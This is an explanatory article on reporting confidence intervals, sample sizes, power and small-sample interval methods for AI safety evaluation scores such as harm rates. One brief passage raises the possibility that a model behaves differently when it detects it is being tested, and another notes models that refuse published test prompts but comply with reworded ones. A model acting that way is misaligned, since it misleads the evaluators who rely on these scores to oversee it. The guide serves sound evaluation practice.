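# Reporting confidence intervals and sample sizes for AI safety evaluation scores, and labelling provisional results

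## What an evaluation score estimates and what an interval says

A safety evaluation gives an AI system a limited number of prompts or tasks and reports a score. Developers, regulators and outside testers use these scores to judge how often a system gives dangerous help or whether a new safeguard works. They nearly always care about behaviour well beyond the prompts and tasks they tried, so the score is an estimate with some error.

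Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 100 requests for dangerous help and the chatbot complies with 3 of them, for a score of 3%. Another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a different score, even with the same chatbot and settings. If the chatbot complies with exactly 3% of all such requests, and the evaluator draws each set of 100 at random, the chatbot will comply with exactly three requests in only about 23% of the sets. It will comply with none in about 5% of the sets and with six or more in about 8%. Two competent evaluators could therefore report scores of 0% and 6% for the same chatbot.

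### Items, trials and rates

An *item* is one prompt, question or task in an evaluation, so each of the 100 requests is an item. A *trial* is one independent observation, and in this example each item supplies one. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* both use "trial" more broadly, for any single attempt at an item. Independence matters for the arithmetic below. Five attempts at one prompt share whatever is peculiar to that prompt, so they carry less information than single attempts at five different prompts. When the system is an agent, which works through a task in many steps with software tools, a trial may be a whole agent run. In red teaming, where people attack a system to find its failures, a trial may be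 a whole campaign. A *run* of the evaluation itself is one pass through all the items under fixed settings.

The *harm rate* is the share of trials in which the system produced an output that the scoring rule counts as harmful. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, applies the rule. Security researchers often report an *attack success rate* instead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of attack goals that the attacker achieved and so depends on how many attempts each goal allows. If every request has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer at each attempt, an attacker with 50 attempts per request will succeed on about 78% of the requests (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). An earlier study put 160 unmodified prompts to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and reported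 31% success with one attempt each. Chouldechova and her colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the same prompts at a high randomness setting and got 83%. The two tests used different graders, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

The 3% can be an estimate of two different things. *New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on exactly the items in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, expected performance on the wider population of items that the test items represent. The same distinction applies to harm rates. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same request, its harm rate on these 100 requests is exactly 3%, but its harm rate on requests of this kind remains uncertain. (Real systems' answers to a repeated request vary somewhat, even with the randomness setting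 at zero.) Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of items, and NIST found pairs of models that might differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. Most safety claims concern the wider population. Miller (2024) bases his whole analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* on the assumption that the items were drawn at random from a very large, unseen "super-population" of possible items.

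### The standard error

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value that is due to the draw of the sample. For a harm rate it follows in three steps. Score each trial 1 if the output was harmful and 0 if not; with a true harm rate p, such a score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent trials has that variance divided by n. The square root brings the result back into the units of the rate:

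SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows the true p, so the evaluator uses the observed rate instead. For 3 harmful answers in 100 trials, SE = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. When a grader gives partial credit, Miller uses the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. For scores of 0 and 1, this gives almost the same result as the first formula.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent trials is roughly normally distributed, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The textbook 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The same 3% score has very different intervals at different sample sizes.

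| Harmful answers / trials | Standard error (points) | Simple 95% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 100 | 1.71 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 6.7 |
| 30 / 1,000 | 0.54 | 1.9% to 4.1% | 2.1 |
| 300 / 10,000 | 0.17 | 2.7% to 3.3% | 0.67 |

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so four times as many trials halve it and a hundred times as many make it ten times narrower. The lower limit in the first row is negative, which is impossible for a rate, because the formula uses a normal approximation that is poor with only three harmful answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

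### What the 95% refers to

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, take this definition from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory in the 1930s. They explain that the 95% is the success rate of the procedure, which gives different intervals for different random samples. Once calculated, a reported interval such as 1.9% to 4.1% is fixed, and it either contains the true harm rate or does not.

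A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals contain the true value. Actual coverage can fall well short of the stated 95%. With a true harm rate of 3% and 100 trials, the simple interval above contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses happen when the sample contains zero or one harmful answer. The whole interval then lies below the true rate and understates the harm, which is the worse error for a safety claim.

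A 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 4.1% does not imply a 95% probability that the true harm rate lies in that range, though it is commonly misread that way. Neyman himself rejected that reading. Morey and his co-authors show why with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two measurements and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. These intervals contain the true value half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But each reported interval either certainly contains the true value or certainly does not, so nobody should assign it a probability of 50%.

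They also warn against reading an interval's width as a direct measure of precision. Suppose two evaluators each draw 100 prompts from the same population. One sees a single harmful answer and gets an interval 3.9 percentage points wide; the other sees five and gets one 8.5 points wide. The first has not learned more than the second, and anyone pooling the two sets would weight them equally, giving 6 harmful answers in 200. The problem is small in large samples, because the observed rate varies little from one sample to the next.

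A reader who wants a probability for the true value needs a *credible interval*, a range that holds the true value with a stated probability, given a prior and the data. The prior is the evaluator's belief, before the test, about how likely each harm rate is. With a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 3 harmful answers in 100 give a 95% credible interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. An evaluator who had already seen 10 harmful answers in 1,000 trials of a near-identical earlier version, and counted them as fully relevant, would get 0.7% to 2.0%. The second range depends on the assumption that the two versions behave alike. A report has to name its method as well as the interval, because the label does not always show which kind of interval it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for AI evaluations, uses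 the term "confidence interval" for simplicity even where the method produces a credible interval.

A second evaluator's score, from a new sample of the same size, will fall inside the first evaluator's 95% interval about 83% of the time, not 95%. Both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score alone. *On variation and uncertainty* gives the same 83% figure for replications in general.

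Trained researchers make these mistakes, so readers of evaluation reports will too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. One common misunderstanding was reading a confidence interval as a probability range around the true value.

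### Errors outside the interval

All of this concerns *sampling error*, the chance variation that comes from sampling. *Bias* is a consistent difference between the score and the quantity of interest, and more trials do not reduce it. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% therefore holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct.

Suppose the chatbot would comply with 8% of requests from determined users, but with only 3% on average when the evaluator words the requests mildly. The bias is then 5 percentage points, and the typical total error is √(bias² + SE²), where SE is the standard error. With 100 trials, that is √(5² + 1.7²) = 5.3 points. With 10,000 trials, it is 5.0. Running a hundred times as many trials barely improves accuracy, but it produces an interval of 2.7% to 3.3%, which looks authoritative even though it is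 far from 8%.

The mild wording is a case of weak elicitation. Elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without it an evaluation can significantly misestimate a model's abilities. The estimate is usually too low, but it can also be too high if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same items that produce the final score, so the guide calls for separate sets of items.

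Test items that a model has already seen in training also distort its score. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the effect on ability tests, where models score higher on familiar problems. On a test of refusals, the measured harm rate will probably be too low, since a model may have learned to refuse the published prompts but still comply with reworded versions. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* gives this kind of contamination as the reason for hiding it.

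It is harder to rule out that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", but a model may change its behaviour without making any, and how to measure such cases remains an open research question.

Unrepresentative prompts can raise or lower the score. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" prompts mentioned above and found that many were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts on political activities, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. The original study had reported attack success above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. An interval around that number would have shown the uncertainty in how often the models answered mostly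 borderline or acceptable prompts, rather than clearly harmful ones.

### Why scores appeared without error bars

Machine-learning researchers have traditionally treated benchmarks as contests. Miller, writing from Anthropic in November 2024, described a "highest number is best" mentality in which papers print the top result in bold and often don't test whether its lead exceeds chance. He noted some exceptions. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, had popularised intervals for its ratings, and Meta's Llama 3 report gave simple intervals for several tests, though Miller thought some of those were too narrow and others too wide. He recommended reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a later paper, still described adoption as uneven and noted that evaluation pipelines often treat language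 models as if they returned one fixed answer to each input.

Ignorance of statistics does not fully explain why evaluations of language models so rarely report an interval. In February 2025 Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about this. Gelman had no answer, but an OpenAI employee replied that there was no deep reason, and blamed bad historical convention, some laziness, and the wish to write for a worldwide audience. He wrote that the company did measure error bars internally, but that it was easy to be confused about what they meant. In his example, one trained model takes a science test with 150 questions in three topics and answers each question ten times. The sample size could be 1, 3, 150 or 1,500, depending on what the error bar is supposed to cover.

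## Deciding the claim and the sample size before the run

The 150-question science test had four possible sample sizes because its score could support several claims. An evaluator has to choose the claim first, because it determines the number of items and of repeats per item. It helps to write these choices down before the run, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever claim the data support.

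### These prompts or all such prompts

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) bases its methods on the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A developer needs benchmark accuracy to know whether a patch changed the answers to 200 fixed prompts, while a regulator needs generalized accuracy to know how often users will get dangerous help.

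The two have different errors because an evaluation samples twice. In the two-level model of *Beyond the Singular* (2025), every item has its own probability of success, and each answer is a random draw given that probability. For harm, let pᵢ be the chance that prompt i produces a harmful answer. The *between-item variance* τ² is the variance of pᵢ across the population of prompts. The *within-item variance* σ² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the chance variation among answers to the same prompt. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of the score is:

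- for the wider population: (τ² + σ²/K) / n
- for exactly these items: σ² / (nK)

The second formula has no τ² because the test items are fixed. The simple standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated from one answer per item, includes both τ² and σ², since p(1 − p) = τ² + σ². It is therefore correct for the wider population of items but too large for the fixed test.

Suppose 200 prompts have chances of a harmful answer spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the variance between prompts (τ²) is 1/12 and the average variance within a prompt (σ²) is 1/6. With one answer per prompt, the 95% margin is ±6.9 percentage points for the wider population of prompts and ±5.7 for these 200. With ten answers per prompt, the margins are ±4.4 and ±1.8. Evaluators who collect only one answer per prompt cannot calculate the margin for these 200 prompts, because they cannot separate the variation within prompts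 from the variation between prompts. Evaluators who report that margin have to limit their claim to "these 200 prompts".

### Modelling the items

Keller and colleagues also recommend a regression method, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In its usual form, it models the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the sum of one number for the AI system's ability and one for the item's difficulty. It assumes that the difficulties come from a single distribution, typically a bell curve, and estimates its width. Generalized accuracy is the average success rate over that whole distribution, including difficulties that no test item had.

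NIST tried this on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond every method gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple interval was the widest, a method that used repeated answers gave a narrower one, and the regression gave the narrowest.

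The regression also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were especially difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. The split between τ² and σ² is the most useful output for planning. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Answers to any one table question were more consistent than answers to any one logic question, but the table questions differed more from each other. Repeating questions would therefore improve precision more on the logic task, and adding new questions would improve it more on the table task.

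The extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, and NIST claims it only for a well-specified model. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions. But all three benchmarks measure ability, and refusal data may look different. If a chatbot never complies with most prompts but often complies with a few, a single bell curve may fit the data badly. An evaluator who uses the regression on refusals should report the simple interval next to the regression result.

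### How many items

If the claim is a single rate with a stated margin m, the number of items comes from turning the interval formula round: n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m². An expected harm rate of 3% with a margin of ±1 point needs 1,118 prompts. (A claim that harm is rarer than some small rate needs a different calculation; "below 1%" takes about 300 trials without a single harmful answer.)

A claim about a difference needs three more terms. The *significance level* is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. *Power* is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, usually 80%. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference the design will detect with that power.

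The sample size follows from these. At the 5% level, an observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, so it must equal 2.80 standard errors. Miller writes the variance of the difference out in full and solves for n:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

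Here δ is the minimum detectable effect. The σ² terms are the within-item variances of systems A and B, and the K terms are the numbers of answers per item. ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two systems' expected scores. When both systems are tested on the same items, ω² equals the sum of their between-item variances minus twice the covariance of their expected scores, so it is smaller if the same items are hard for both.

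Miller's example contains an error. It assumes two models whose item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no within-item variance and a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, so ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The paper gives 1/9, which would be right for a correlation of one third. Its sample size for a 3-point difference is therefore 969 questions, but the correct figure is 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.03² ≈ 727. As of February 2026, the paper's public record listed only the original November 2024 version, with no correction.

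The mistake is on the cautious side here, but it also affects a second example, where sampling ten answers instead of one for each of 198 questions reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With ω² = 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 13.2 and 7.5. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions also comes from the 969. It is not a general rule, because n depends on the variances and on the square of δ.

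Most safety scores are harmful-or-not. For such scores, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the whole variance of the difference with one answer per item as

p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√( p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B) )

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same item. Suppose a developer hopes that a new safeguard cuts the harm rate from 5% to 3%, and ρ is 0.3. The variance is 0.0543, and n = 7.85 × 0.0543 / 0.02² ≈ 1,066 prompts, each put to both versions. With different prompts for each version, the test would need about 1,504 per version.

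Kotawala checked the formula by resampling real leaderboard data for three pairs of models, and the recommended n gave power within 0.03 of 0.80. The paper wrongly describes Miller's formula as unpaired, although the formula's ω² includes the covariance. It also gives a useful warning about software. Three common sources, including G*Power and an R package, give the sample size for separate groups in a form that users may be tempted to multiply by 1 − ρ. For a comparison of 65% with 60% at ρ = 0.3, that shortcut gives 515 items when the test needs 1,028.

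The minimum detectable effect depends on which systems are compared as well as on the benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering systems, calculates it as roughly 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of items on which the two systems disagree and n is the number of items. With 400 items, it is 3.1 points if the systems disagree on 5% of them and 6.3 points if they disagree on 20%. Power drops below one half only for effects smaller than about 70% of the minimum detectable effect, so the audit is too broad in describing effects below the minimum as "more often missed than found".

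The variances have to come from earlier data or a pilot, and a pilot needs several answers per item to separate σ² from τ². *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin to the result. The margin should be generous for rare harms, because two harmful answers in a pilot of 50 prompts are compatible with a rate from about 1% to 13%. The difference δ should be the smallest change that would matter to whoever uses the evaluation, not an estimate from the pilot. Putting the observed difference into the formula after the run and treating the resulting power as evidence for or against the finding is a well-known misuse, which Kotawala also warns against.

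The n from the formula can be too small for two reasons. Related items, such as ten rewordings of one request, carry less information than the same number of independent items. The formula also relies on the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warn against, so an answer below a few hundred is a rough guide at best.

### Repeats per item

Repeats reduce only the σ² part of the variance. If difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to every item cuts the variance of a generalized score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. A more typical refusal test might have one prompt in ten with a 50% chance of a harmful answer and no risk on the rest. Then τ² = 0.0225 and σ² = 0.025, and repeats help even less. This is how wide the interval for the wider population remains, compared with one answer per item:

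| Answers per item | Difficulty spread evenly | One prompt in ten risky | Same number of answers, all on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% | 71% |
| 4 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 73% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 69% | – |

Repeated answers help more when two systems are compared on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to the same question for a very large number of model pairs. Similar models tend to fail on the same questions, so much of the variance between questions cancels in the difference between their scores, and the variance between repeated answers was typically larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant with one answer per question and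 no pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers to each lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Those figures are 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. At 80% power, the detectable difference rises from 11 points to about 15, so a report that quotes a detectable difference also has to state the power.

A model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it picks each next word. Lowering it can reduce within-item variance, but Miller advises against this because it also changes the behaviour under test. Suppose one prompt in ten has a 40% chance of a harmful answer at the setting customers use, and the others have none. The true harm rate is 4%. If the model always gives its most likely answer at temperature zero, it will refuse every prompt, and the evaluator will report 0%.

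Lowering the temperature may not even reduce the variance. If difficulty is spread evenly across prompts, making each prompt give the same result every time leaves the total variance at 1/4 and moves all of it between prompts, where repeats can't reduce it. Wang points out that lowering the temperature also changes the expected score, whereas averaging several answers does not.

### How far to trust one answer per prompt

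For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.5% of cases. The match rate was 95.1% with three answers and 97.8% with ten.

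The reference here is the same 20 answers, so the agreement is somewhat inflated and must reach 100% at 20 answers. The 92.5% also combines different temperatures. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0, but the reference for those figures was only five answers, so the overlap is a bigger problem. If a model splits evenly between two labels on a prompt, a single answer will agree with the majority of its own set of five about 69% of the time, while a fresh answer would match only half the time.

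Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label across the five runs. Some of those changes occurred because the grader gave different labels to identical answers.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which is sensible for anyone who wants a verdict on each prompt, for example to decide which ones need a fix. Single answers are wrong in both directions, and their average is an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate, so a harm rate based on them is not necessarily wrong by 7.5 points. A harm rate should count all the answers, because majority labels can be less accurate than single answers. One of Larsen's prompts drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full compliances, so its majority label is "partial" even though the model fully complied 40% of the time.

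Many scores are published without the number of runs used to produce them. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation ran more than once.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If a new item costs no more than another answer to an old one, the evaluator should buy new items and ask each question once. In practice a good prompt often costs far more than an answer, because somebody with expertise has to write and check it. Minimising (τ² + σ²/K)/n for a fixed budget gives the best number of answers per item:

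K = √( (cost of an item / cost of an answer) × (σ² / τ²) )

If a prompt in the refusal test above, with one risky prompt in ten, costs $20 to write and an answer costs $1 to produce and grade, then K = √(20 × 1.11) ≈ 4.7, or about five answers per prompt. A budget of $5,000 pays for 200 prompts with five answers each, and the margin around a 5% harm rate is ±2.3 points. The same budget would give ±2.8 points with 238 prompts and one answer each, or ±2.7 points with 125 prompts and 20 answers each. Any number from three to eight answers per prompt gives a margin within 3% of the best margin.

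For a claim about a fixed set of items, the error depends only on the total number of answers, so there is nothing to balance. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes repeating a task until the interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out, instead of fixing K in advance. Tasks with stable results then need fewer runs, but others can need many. With the interval that Ortin recommends for pass-or-fail results and a target width of 10 points, a prompt that never produces a harmful answer needs 35 runs, and one that does so half the time needs about 380. The evaluator has to set the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping when the result looks good biases it.

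Some of the money may have to go to a second judge. Anand studied answers that a language model scores from 0 to 5, and found that judges disagree about which systems are better and that adding items does not average out this disagreement. With one judge and unlimited items, the smallest detectable difference was still 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published papers Anand checked was 0.28 points. The panel behind the 0.40 to 1.09 range included a deliberately weak judge, and the problem was much smaller with only current models as judges. It nearly disappeared when judges compared two answers directly.

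### When the budget is too small

If the developer who needs 1,066 prompts to detect a fall from 5% to 3% can run only 300, power drops to about 32%, and the test will probably miss a real improvement. An observed fall must be at least 2.6 points to be significant, so if the test does detect the improvement, the developer will publish a figure that exaggerates the true 2-point fall.

The developer can keep the 300 prompts and claim less. They are enough to detect a fall from 5% to about 1.5%, which may be sufficient if the safeguard is so expensive that only a large effect would justify it. The developer could also run each of the 300 prompts many times on both versions and report a change on those prompts alone, without making a claim about the wider population. Miller suggests using the formula to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

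If the developer runs the test anyway, it should report the estimate and its interval without a verdict. An observed fall of 2 points on 300 prompts has an interval from a rise of 0.6 points to a fall of 4.6. This interval is compatible with a useless safeguard and with one that removes nearly all the harm, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary.

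## Intervals for a pass rate from a small sample

Tests that need expert authors often have only a few dozen items. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 15 competition maths problems and another of 75 machine-learning contests. With so few items, two standard methods can give quite different intervals for the same score.

The examples here use the *pass rate*, the share of items on which the system behaved as the scoring rule requires. The harm rate is 100% minus the pass rate, and subtracting both ends of the pass-rate interval from 100% gives the harm-rate interval. For example, if a system passes 18 of 20 items, a pass-rate interval of 70% to 97% gives a harm-rate interval of 3% to 30%.

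All the methods below assume independent items from one population, with one answer to each. Related prompts and repeated answers need other formulas.

### Five methods

Let k be the number of passes, n the number of items and p̂ = k/n the observed pass rate.

The *normal approximation*, which statisticians also call the Wald interval, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

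The Wald interval assumes that the observed pass rate p̂ is roughly normally distributed around the true rate p, and that the standard error calculated from p̂ is accurate enough.

The *Wilson interval* drops the second assumption. It tests every candidate value of p using the standard error that this candidate would itself produce, and keeps those for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

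( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 18 passes in 20, z²/n is 0.192, so the centre is (0.9 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.836. The half-width is 0.137 and the interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. The centre is lower than the observed 90% because the formula in effect adds about two passes and two failures to the data.

The 95% *Clopper-Pearson interval* for k passes in n trials is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly rather than a normal approximation. Its lower end is the pass rate at which the probability of k or more passes is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer passes is 2.5%. These equal the 2.5% quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). With no passes the lower end is 0%, and with no failures the upper end is 100%.

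If a Bayesian evaluator starts from a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally likely, the posterior distribution after k passes in n trials is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% credible interval. For 18 passes in 20 trials, the posterior is Beta(19, 3), and a spreadsheet's inverse Beta function gives an interval from 69.6% to 97.0%.

The *bootstrap* estimates the interval by simulation instead of a formula. The computer draws n results at random, with replacement, from the n observed results and records the pass rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recorded rates is the interval. The method assumes that the observed sample represents the population well.

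| Method | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 22 of 50 | Coverage if the true rate is 90% and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% | 30.2% to 57.8% | 88% |
| Bootstrap | 75% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 30% to 58% | 88% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% | 31.2% to 57.7% | 96% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% | 31.1% to 57.8% | 96% |
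| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% | 30.0% to 58.7% | 99% |

For 22 passes out of 50, the methods agree to within about one percentage point at each end, so the choice hardly matters. For 18 out of 20, the lower ends of the normal and Wilson intervals are seven points apart. For 20 out of 20, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width at 100%, which would mean complete certainty from only 20 items.

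The credible interval for 20 passes out of 20 has an upper limit of 99.9% because it excludes 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, even though a pass rate of 100% fits the data best. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit on the harm rate should use a one-sided bound after a perfect score.

### Where the normal approximation breaks down

When every item passes or every item fails, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the standard error and the interval's width are also zero. With 14 or more items, the interval extends above 100% whenever there are one, two or three failures. This follows from Bowyer and colleagues' condition that the interval extends outside the 0–100% range when the rarer outcome's share is below 1/(1 + n/z²).

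Both faults appeared in real results, including those from a 20-question test in which language models had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. The normal intervals had no width for some models and extended below 0% or above 100% for others.

Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the values above 100% but does not improve the coverage. If the true pass rate is 90%, a 20-item test has a 12% chance of producing no failures. The interval is then a single point at 100%, which excludes the true rate. These perfect scores account for nearly all of the coverage shortfall in the table.

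Coverage can also change suddenly and drastically after a small change in the sample size or the true rate, according to *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025). With 20 items, the normal interval covers a true pass rate of 85.5% about 95% of the time, but covers one of 85.4% only about 81% of the time. This is because the interval for 19 passes starts at 85.45%, so it includes 85.5% but not 85.4%. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which coverage applies.

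The bootstrap fails for the same reason. Each resampled item has probability p̂ of being a pass, so the resampled scores have variance p̂(1 − p̂)/n, the same as in the normal formula. If the sample contains no failures, neither does any resample, so drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 doesn't widen the interval. The problem is harder to notice with the bootstrap because its interval stays between 0% and 100%.

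### How often each method covers the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true pass rates. They drew 100 pass rates at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 datasets in all. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals at each level contained the true rate. Five repeats with different random seeds gave nearly identical results.

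The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated levels, especially in the smallest datasets. Even with 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to their stated levels at all four sizes. For any coverage the normal and bootstrap intervals achieved, another method achieved the same coverage with a narrower interval.

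The design favours the Bayesian method, because a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average, at any sample size, when the true rates come from the distribution the analyst uses as a prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew true rates that clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, while the analyst kept the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this error shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

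An average over all rates can also hide poor coverage at the low harm rates that matter for safety. With 100 trials and a true harm rate of 3%, the normal interval's coverage is about 80%, not 92.5%. The credible interval from a uniform prior can also have poor coverage at low rates. If the true harm rate is 2%, a test with 30 items has a 12% chance of two or more harmful answers, and the interval then starts above 2%. Its coverage is therefore only 88%, though here the error overstates the harm.

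The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* give more weight to extreme pass rates. They use 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of which are at most 10% or at least 90%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of pass rate and sample size.

| 95% interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 17% |
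| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 17% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 91% |

The failures were milder when the same study drew small samples from real benchmark results, because real benchmarks contain fewer extreme scores. The normal interval contained the true value 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.9% with 100. The paper strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail scores.

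### Wilson or Clopper-Pearson

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, as long as the items are independent. A test with 20 items has only 21 possible results, so no ordinary method can give exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. A method that never falls below 95% must usually exceed it, and Clopper-Pearson does so by giving wider intervals. Bowyer and colleagues call it overly conservative and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

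They explain the extra width by describing Clopper-Pearson as the Bayesian interval with its uniform prior removed. The lower end comes from a Beta distribution with one fewer pass than the uniform-prior posterior, and the upper end from a Beta distribution with one fewer failure, so both ends move outwards.

The drawback of Clopper-Pearson intervals is fairly small. In the simulations with 12 pass rates, they were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average, and their coverage averaged 97.6%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the drawback "modest" and lets the user choose any of the methods except the normal approximation. It found that Wilson's coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but fell to about 89% with 11 items and a true rate of 95%.

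That paper recommends the *Agresti-Coull interval*, which explicitly adds the two extra passes and two extra failures and then applies the normal formula. Its coverage never fell below 92.5%. It is easy to explain, but its upper limit can still exceed 100%. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives 81.0% to 102.9%.

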